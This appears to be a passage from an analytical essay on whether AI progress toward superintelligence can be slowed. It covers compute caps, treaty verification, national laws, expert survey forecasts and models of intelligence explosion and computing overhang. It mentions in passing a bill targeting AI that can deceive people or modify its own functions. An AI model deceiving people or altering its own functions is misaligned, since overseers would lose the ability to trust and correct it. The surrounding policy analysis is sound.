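2. tests of every new model before release
3. a "speed limit" on AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves
4. a substantial limit on the overall rate of progress, or even a pause

Only the last two would directly slow progress. Altman said that pacing does not mean stopping and that progress would remain rapid, though slower than it could be. Such a slowdown would threaten the strong form of the premise but not the other forms.

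### The case against a halt

Opponents argue first that a country that stops will lose to one that doesn't. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, was among those who made this point on the day Amodei's essay came out. Amodei largely agrees, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, because otherwise Chinese projects will pull ahead. Scher and colleagues estimated that if America paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If that estimate is still about right, then by Amodei's reasoning democracies could safely delay only once, for about six months at most.

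A joint halt would remove this problem if each side could check on the other. Most ways of checking still need years of development, according to Scher and Thiergart, though inspectors inside data centres could often substitute for the missing technology. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact needs enforceable brakes rather than trust. The nuclear test ban supports this view, since rivals kept to it while they had thousands of warheads aimed at each other. But seismometers can detect nuclear tests from abroad, without the permission that inspectors would need to enter a data centre.

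Others worry about who would set the limits. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that Amodei's plan would let a few powerful laboratories in one country decide them for everyone. Sacks said that if the companies did not slow down voluntarily, their appeal was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the firms they are supposed to restrain. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers, but reply that an unregulated race could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

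A halt would also do harm by postponing medical and scientific advances, including some that might protect people from other catastrophes. Grace reports the further objection that fast progress now may make later progress smoother. If chips accumulated during a pause, developers could use them all at once when it ended, making progress sudden instead of gradual.

Keeping a ban in place for decades may be harder than agreeing on one. Suppose a ban has a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year, through a change of government, a crisis or successful cheating. Its chance of surviving fifty years is then 0.98⁵⁰, or 36 per cent, and its chance of lasting a century is 13 per cent. The 2 per cent is only an illustration, but the calculation supports Chalmers's doubt that prevention could succeed indefinitely. A fifty-year delay would still matter a great deal to the people alive during it, and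 Grace fairly objects that people who call a temporary ban pointless treat any delay short of forever as no delay at all.

### Why a fixed cap weakens

The treaty's limits count operations, and developers keep learning to do more with each one. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, close to the estimate from 231 language models. A run at the cap is then worth three times as much effective compute after one year, nine times after two, and

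3 × 3 × 3 = 27

times after three. The legal limit would still be 10²⁴ FLOP, but a run of that size would do what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the methods in use when the treaty began. After 5.7 years it would match a run the size of Grok 4's.

This is probably too fast for a world with a cap, since efficiency improved only about 1.3- to 1.9-fold a year in experiments at a small, fixed scale. The slower rates make a big difference to how long a cap stays useful:

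| Time under a fixed cap | Gain at 3× a year | Gain at 1.9× | Gain at 1.3× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3× | 1.9× | 1.3× |
| 3 years | 27× | 6.9× | 2.2× |
| 5 years | 243× | 25× | 3.7× |
| 10 years | 59,000× | 610× | 14× |

At the slowest rate, a run at the cap would take about 24 years to match Grok 4.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) distinguishes algorithmic advances that depend on compute from those that do not. A cap on compute would suppress the first kind but do less to stop the second, because researchers can often invent methods with little compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett estimated the compute used to develop 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among the innovations that used significant resources, compute requirements doubled each year, but Barnett still found that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic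 progress dramatically. Barnett's study estimates the compute needed to invent a method, while the experiments in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* measure how much the method then helps a small model. Both could be right, in which case research under a cap would continue but improve models more slowly.

Better hardware makes a limit on total operations cheaper to evade, though the limit itself stays the same. An H100 working at 40 per cent of its peak speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At a rent of $2 an hour per chip, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1.4 million. If performance per dollar improves by 49 per cent a year, the same run costs $420,000 after three years. If algorithmic efficiency also triples each year, matching the original run's results would then cost about $16,000.

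### Lower the cap, or restrict research too

Governments could offset better methods by lowering the compute cap. If methods became three times as efficient each year, governments would have to divide the cap by three every year to hold ability constant. It would fall from 10²⁴ FLOP to 3.7 × 10²² after three years, and after 4.2 years it would reach 10²², the level below which the draft treaty requires no monitoring.

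The limit on unmonitored chips would also have to shrink. At the speed assumed above, sixteen H100s in a basement would need about five years to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. After three years of threefold annual gains, they could produce an equally able model in 67 days. Dividing the limit by three every year would lower it from sixteen chips to one in two and a half years. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they consider it wrong to monitor those even if governments could.

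That is why their treaty restricts research. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to track through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs use only approved methods. The restrictions are meant to prevent sudden jumps as well as steady progress. By one estimate, the Transformer alone brought a 7.2-fold gain, equal to about two years of ordinary progress, and nobody would have had much warning of it.

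The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how badly a ban on research can fail. Vaccine and weapons laboratories look alike from outside, and an AI researcher needs even less equipment than a microbiologist. The number of skilled researchers is also becoming a poorer guide to how much research is under way, because AI does a growing share of the work. The draft treaty restricts the training of new models but lets existing ones run, and its designers said that a halt must come before AI can automate much of AI research. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up research there, so governments that adopted the treaty now would probably have to control the use of existing models too.

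A stricter plan would dismantle the chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country that later broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, whereas one that had kept its chips could move quickly. They rejected the plan because it would also end the safe use of current AI.

### What governments have enacted

As of December 2026, no law in force in the United States, the European Union or China caps how capable an AI model may become. The EU's AI Act comes closest, but its compute threshold only triggers duties. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must normally assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine developers and to restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. A company that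 meets its duties may still train a model of any size.

The Act also requires the Commission to amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using such thresholds only as a first filter, because compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and the link is likely to weaken. Regulators could reasonably raise a threshold used this way so that it continues to identify the most powerful models, but they would have to lower a cap meant to halt progress.

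The United States has fewer binding rules. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California has since required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Its law opens frontier development to more scrutiny but does not limit its pace.

China regulates what AI services offer the public, with rules that direct the industry and also help it grow. Its 2023 rules on generative AI make providers responsible for illegal content and require security assessments for services that could influence public opinion, but they exempt AI that companies research or develop but have not released to the public. Later rules require labels on AI-generated material. A change to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 promises state support for AI research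 and computing infrastructure alongside stronger safety supervision.

Only one measure before these legislatures is clearly intended to stop progress towards superintelligence. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines the banned systems partly as ones that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. That is a much lower bar than superintelligence as Good or Chalmers defined it, and today's best models may already be close to meeting it. Offenders would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill also covers warning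 signs such as the ability to deceive people or modify the system's own functions.

The bill would make the strong form of the premise false in the United States for as long as the pause lasted. It could not by itself stop work in other countries, though it would direct the government to seek international bans. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

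The obstacle is competition between countries, which Chalmers heard about at West Point. In the week the bill appeared, Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and promised to keep America's lead over China. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that a few days later, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026) describes plans to discuss risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel. These plans don't commit either side to slow down. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw a shared risk but expected competition to continue.

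Harris was therefore wrong that nobody could find a way to slow or stop AI development, but a decade after his talk no major government has done so. Deliberate limits are least likely to defeat the weak form of the premise, because that would take a ban that covers every capable country and never lapses. The strong form is more vulnerable because the United States could slow the growth of training compute by itself. Most of the largest training runs take place there, and American companies design most of the chips.

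## Surveys and models: how forecasts change when progress slows

A slowdown in computing progress, whether deliberate or not, would delay the date at which machines surpass people, but many published forecasts don't allow for one. Survey designers have told their experts to ignore disruption, and modellers often extend recent trends in spending and chips without asking what might end them. Such forecasts assume that computing will keep improving, so their dates can't be evidence that it will. Comparing forecasts with and without a slowdown shows how much the dates depend on that assumption.

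### The condition in expert surveys

In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups of experts when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They called this high-level machine intelligence. Of the 549 people they approached, 170 replied (Müller and Bostrom 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance by 2022, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075. But Müller and Bostrom had told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

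The instruction to assume continued progress is reasonable, because experts on AI know more about the difficulty of the problem than about the risk of war. But it makes citing the 2040 forecast as a reason to expect continued progress circular.

Like Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, Müller and Bostrom's survey assumed that research effort would continue, but it left respondents to judge whether that effort would succeed. About 4 per cent answered that the probability would never reach one half, and 16.5 per cent that it would never reach nine-tenths. Müller and Bostrom excluded these answers from their averages, so the published dates are slightly too early.

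It is also unclear which setbacks count as a major negative disruption. A nuclear war does, but respondents may have disagreed about a collapse in investment, and a treaty to halt AI might not seem negative to someone who supports it. In 2011 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom had used a narrower condition, "Assuming no global catastrophe halts progress", which excludes the disasters on Harris's list but not a ban or a funding crisis. Their respondents' median for an even chance was 2050. There were only 35 respondents, so the ten-year difference may mean nothing.

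The largest surveys kept the broader wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers answered at least some of the questions. High-level machine intelligence now meant machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance of this by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047, if science continued undisrupted. The 50 per cent date had been 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, so nearly all of the change came between 2022 and 2023.

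Grace and her colleagues asked another group of respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, without telling them to assume that science would continue undisrupted. The even-odds date was 2116, almost seventy years later than the date for every task, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The researchers mention expected disruption as one possible reason for the gap, and the effect of thinking through particular occupations first as another.

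Disruption is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Interpolating between the two published points of the forecast for tasks gives roughly 30 per cent in 2037, compared with only 10 per cent for occupations. If disruption alone explained this difference, respondents would have to expect something to derail science in about two-thirds of the cases where machines would otherwise have succeeded by then. Very few AI researchers seem that pessimistic about the next decade. The wording of the questions probably matters more. Even within the question about tasks, respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years put the date for a 50 per cent chance 34 years away, while those who gave years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away.

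A reader can remove the survey's condition by estimating the risk of disruption separately. Suppose a disruption that ends progress has a 1 per cent chance of occurring each year. The chance of getting from 2023 to 2047 without one is 0.99²⁴, or 79 per cent. If the disruption is unrelated to how hard AI is, the survey's 50 per cent falls to between 39 and 50 per cent. It stays above 39 per cent because machines might succeed before the disruption comes. A 1 per cent annual risk is higher than the estimates of permanent collapse in the section on past cases. A temporary disruption would mainly delay the date.

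The 2023 survey also asked how AI progress would have changed if the field had received only half as much of each input over the previous decade. Respondents regarded every input as important, but thought that halving the fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress most, and halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms least. An unexpectedly large number answered that halving an input would have made no difference or would have prevented any progress, so some probably misunderstood the question.

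### The newest surveys and their record

A more recent panel, surveyed in April and May 2026, estimated whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive as well as when. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100. The survey defined AGI as a system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost, and required most of the panel to agree that it existed. If AGI arrives before 2100, the median date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, also gave an 80 per cent chance, with a median date of 2047.

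Headlines that cite 2050 leave out the 20 per cent chance of failure. Once that is included, the overall chance of success reaches 50 per cent when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5 per cent (0.5 ÷ 0.8), around 2057. The seven-year difference is approximate because the calculation treats the medians of separate answers as if one person had given them all. The 20 per cent covers every reason for failure, from disasters and bans to the possibility that the task is too hard. It is the closest these surveys come to an expert judgement on the premise, although respondents might also have doubted that the panel would agree.

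Other methods give earlier dates. A review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), puts the central estimates of prediction markets and compute-based models in the 2030s. Part of the difference comes from definitions, since many of these forecasts don't require AI to be able to do every task.

Recent experience suggests that the survey dates are too late. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with eighteen months of results. AI experts underestimated the pace of progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, more than most of the panel expected. AI reached 94 per cent by September 2026. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, the median date for solving a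 famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Spending on computing has kept growing, so eighteen months of good results are little evidence of what would happen if it stopped growing. Todd also found that forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic growth so far. Someone could reasonably move the survey forecasts to much earlier dates and still think those dates depend on progress keeping its recent pace over the next few years.

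### A thousandfold gain at different speeds

How much would slower progress matter? Take the growth in training budgets of 3.5-fold a year, the 1.49-fold growth in price-performance, and a threefold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency. Multiplied together, they increase effective compute by

3.5 × 1.49 × 3 ≈ 15.6

times a year. A thousandfold gain then takes ln 1,000 ÷ ln 15.6, or about 2.5 years. The thousandfold target is arbitrary, but the ratios between the times in the table would be the same for any other.

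| What keeps improving | Growth in effective compute per year | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Spending, price-performance and algorithms | 15.6× | 2.5 years |
| Price-performance and algorithms | 4.5× | 4.6 years |
| Algorithms alone | 3× | 6.3 years |
| Price-performance alone | 1.49× | 17 years |

If spending stopped growing today, the wait for a given ability would roughly double. An ability that would take 2.5 years at the present rate of growth would arrive about two years later, a delay that would matter much more to someone trying to finish safety research first than to someone planning a career. If algorithmic progress stopped as well, the delay would be about fifteen years.

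The table is too optimistic because the three rates are not independent. Better algorithms come partly from experiments on growing amounts of compute, and some of them help more at larger scales. In work at a small, fixed scale, algorithmic efficiency improved only 1.3- to 1.9-fold a year. With those rates in place of threefold, the second row becomes 6.6 to 10.4 years and the third becomes 11 to 26 years. Price-performance may also improve more slowly if companies buy fewer chips.

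### Task length when compute slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, forecast AI progress on the assumption that it depends on compute growth. They used METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best systems doubled about every seven months, while compute grew exponentially.

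Their model has two parts:

time horizon ∝ (*A* × *C*)^γ

growth rate of *A* ∝ *E*^λ / *A*^β

*C* is training compute and *A* is algorithmic efficiency, so *A* × *C* is effective compute. *E* is the compute used for experiments. In the second line, more experiments speed up algorithmic progress, but each advance makes the next one harder to find. Algorithms can therefore improve at a steady rate only if *A*^β grows as fast as *E*^λ, which means the growth rate of *A* must be λ/β times that of *E*. If experiments and training use fixed shares of a laboratory's compute, then halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

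To test the first line, Whitfill and his co-authors looked at two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but share their training methods. On a logarithmic scale, time horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line, with a similar slope for both families. They estimated γ at about 0.45, so ten times the effective compute makes the time horizon almost three times as long. By that estimate, doubling the time horizon every seven months requires effective compute to grow about 14-fold a year, close to the 15.6 above. The evidence is limited because it covers only two families, and the line levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

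The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which the news site The Information reported. Compute growth stays near its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. As a result, the forecast for when AI can complete tasks that take a person a month, at 50 per cent reliability, moves from 2029 to 2033. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

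Several checks changed the size of the delay. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for contributions from human researchers as well as experiments, halving the growth of compute reduced the growth of the time horizon by 45 per cent instead of 50. When they assumed that the levelling-off among large models was real, the delay for week-long tasks at 50 per cent reliability rose from two years to seven.

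In the flat-spending row of the table, compute growth falls from 5.2-fold to 1.49-fold a year. By the same rule, algorithmic growth falls with it, from threefold to 1.3-fold. A thousandfold gain would take up to 10.4 years, and somewhat less at first because algorithmic progress would take time to slow. The doubling time for task length would stretch from seven months to about 29. In May 2026 METR measured an 80 per cent time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos. Reaching a working month of 167 hours would take almost six more doublings, until 2029 at the old pace or around 2040 at the slower one.

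If compute stopped growing altogether, algorithms in this model would still improve without a ceiling, but ever more slowly. If λ is 0.5 and efficiency starts out growing threefold a year, it would improve about 19-fold in the first decade, and a thousandfold gain would take more than two centuries. The weak form of the premise would therefore still hold, and arguably the middle form would for a while, but the table's figure of 6.3 years would be far too low.

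The model's main assumption is that experimental compute, rather than the supply of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. Whitfill and his co-authors acknowledge that this rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. The assumption is also hard to reconcile with METR's later finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed without faster growth in training compute, because in the model a lasting doubling requires compute to grow twice as fast. Anthropic may have moved more of its compute to experiments, or researchers, including AI ones, may matter more than the model allows.

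### Explosions on fixed hardware

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Hadshar, MacAskill and Davidson, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops that could begin once AI can design better AI. AI could improve its own software, chip technology, or chip production. Only the software loop needs no new factories, so it could continue even if hardware progress had stopped.

Its speed depends on how productive the first automated researchers are and on the returns parameter *r*. At a threefold annual gain, efficiency doubles every 7.6 months. If automated researchers initially make progress eight times as fast, the first doubling takes just under a month. This example assumes that only research limits the later doublings and that the number of chips stays fixed.

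| *r* | First thousandfold gain | Second thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.2 years | 82 years |
| 1 | 9 months | 9 months |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 2 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 3 days |

Even with an *r* of 0.7, where progress keeps slowing, the first thousandfold gain takes less than the 6.3 years for algorithms alone. The jump in productivity is enough to produce a burst of progress, and *r* determines whether the burst fades.

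The fastest entries should not be taken literally. A laboratory has to train each new system before it can benefit from it, and a large training run takes months. Software can also improve only so far, though nobody knows how far. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden included such a limit in their 2025 model for Forethought, drew the uncertain inputs at random, and held compute constant. They estimated about a 60 per cent chance that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

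Whitfill's and Davidson's models differ on whether researchers can keep improving AI software with the chips they already have. If software progress is limited by the computing power available for experiments, a halt in hardware progress would slow it too. If it is not, hardware only has to improve until machines can replace AI researchers, after which the case for superintelligence would no longer depend on better chips. Studies of substitution between labour and compute do not settle the question.

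### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

In the AI Futures Project's November forecast, Lifland and colleagues expect what they call a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than employ the best human team in the world without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually every task will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown".

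They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growing share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the extra speed-up from each point on an index of ability | July or December 2027 |
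| Keep only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method starts with thousands of possible histories from the group's full model, in which automation speeds up research, which leads to more automation. It keeps only those in which AI is already speeding up progress by about 1.7 times. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026 gives a later date than February, because it implies slower growth.

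The agreement between the rows is weaker evidence than it seems, because all of the methods rely heavily on METR's assessment of one company or on that company's own reports. A mistake in those figures would affect several rows at once. Four of the five methods also extend a recent trend, which assumes that something like the strong form of the premise will hold for another year or so.

That assumption is modest for so short a period, because most of the chips that companies will use in 2027 are already installed or on order. The condition about a deliberate slowdown also makes little difference. If there were a 10 per cent chance of a slowdown before the end of 2027, and it would certainly prevent the result, a forecast of 65 per cent would fall to 58.5 per cent. No government is close to imposing such a slowdown, although the forecasters themselves want the industry to pause. The same condition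 would make a much larger difference to a forecast for 2047.

These dates have also moved quickly. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most aggressive forecaster, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes the group's model at that time, which estimated how much effective compute an automated programmer would need and when a developer would have that much. The group had estimated this requirement by extrapolating METR's time horizons, and in August it added methods based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

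Budgets and chip supply will probably force the growth of training compute to slow between 2029 and 2031. The forecasts have superhuman researchers arriving before then, but if those dates are several years too early, the slowdown will delay the arrival further. In reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explained that its range of dates extends further on the late side than the early side, partly because it projects slower growth in compute and the research workforce in later years. Ten more doublings of effective compute would take about two and a half years starting now, but perhaps a decade starting in 2031.

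### Computing overhang

Slower progress could make superintelligence arrive more suddenly as well as later. Muehlhauser and Salamon pointed out in 2012 that if the software for general intelligence proved very hard to write while computers kept getting cheaper, a great deal of cheap computing power would already be available when the breakthrough came. They called this a computing overhang.

The world's AI chips have the computing power of roughly 20 to 50 million H100s. Each H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, which is also Carlsmith's preferred figure for the human brain. If somebody found brain-like software tomorrow and it used the chips perfectly, the existing stock could run 20 to 50 million copies at human speed. If software instead stalled for ten years while spending stayed flat and price-performance kept growing by 49 per cent a year, the same discovery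 in 2036 could make it possible to run one to three billion copies. Society would have had ten more years to prepare but would face a much larger change.

Neural networks followed a similar pattern. By the 1980s, researchers knew how to train networks with several layers. In 2012 AlexNet, trained on two graphics cards made for video games, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Developers then increased training compute several-fold a year, far faster than chips improved, because they could buy much more hardware than they had been using.

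Gamers had paid for those graphics cards, but AI companies now pay for the most advanced chips, which makes a new overhang less likely. If software stalled, AI companies would earn less than expected and order fewer chips, leaving chipmakers with less money to develop the next generation. Hardware could keep improving rapidly through a long software stall only if some other large group of customers paid for it.

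Others doubt that a breakthrough would arrive all at once. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*, that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. Many companies would be competing to use spare computing power profitably, and each partial advance would put some of it to use. Today's developers already use nearly all the compute they can afford. The argument is strong for methods that improve step by step, but weaker for a method that gives poor results until the last piece is in place.

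### Whether existing hardware is enough

A hardware overhang may already exist, with enough computing power for human-level AI but not yet the software. The oldest way to forecast AI from hardware, which the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, is to estimate how much computing the brain does and predict when machines will match it. By Carlsmith's preferred estimate, a single H100 chip surpassed the brain in 2022. Steven Byrnes has argued that one high-end gaming processor would probably be enough for human-level AI with the right algorithms. If he is right, machines could still match people after a permanent end to hardware progress, provided someone found those algorithms.

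Memory is one reason to doubt that the present stock of chips could hold tens of millions of copies of the brain. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections that store what it has learned. At one byte per synapse, a copy would need 100 terabytes, the memory of about 1,250 H100s, so the present stock could hold only 16,000 to 40,000 copies. A better design might need far fewer bytes, since language models already store more facts than any person knows in a few terabytes or less, but nobody has demonstrated a complete substitute for the brain in so little memory.

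The compute needed for training is more uncertain. In a 2020 forecast, Ajeya Cotra considered several biological estimates of the compute needed to train a transformative AI system. The lowest, about 10²⁴ FLOP, was based on the computation a human brain does while growing up. The highest, about 10⁴¹ FLOP, was based on all the computation done by the nervous systems of our ancestors over evolution. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times the lowest estimate. The highest is about 200 trillion times what Grok 4 used, which is more than any foreseeable budget could pay for.

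Few people expect engineers to have to repeat evolution, and Cotra gave that estimate little weight. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 also favour the lower part of the range, since AI running on existing chips settled questions that specialists had failed to answer for decades. That work was superhuman, but only in one field, where a computer can check the answers. Whether the same chips could support a system that outperforms people at running a company or a clinical trial depends on software that nobody has written yet, and on how many experiments it takes to find it.
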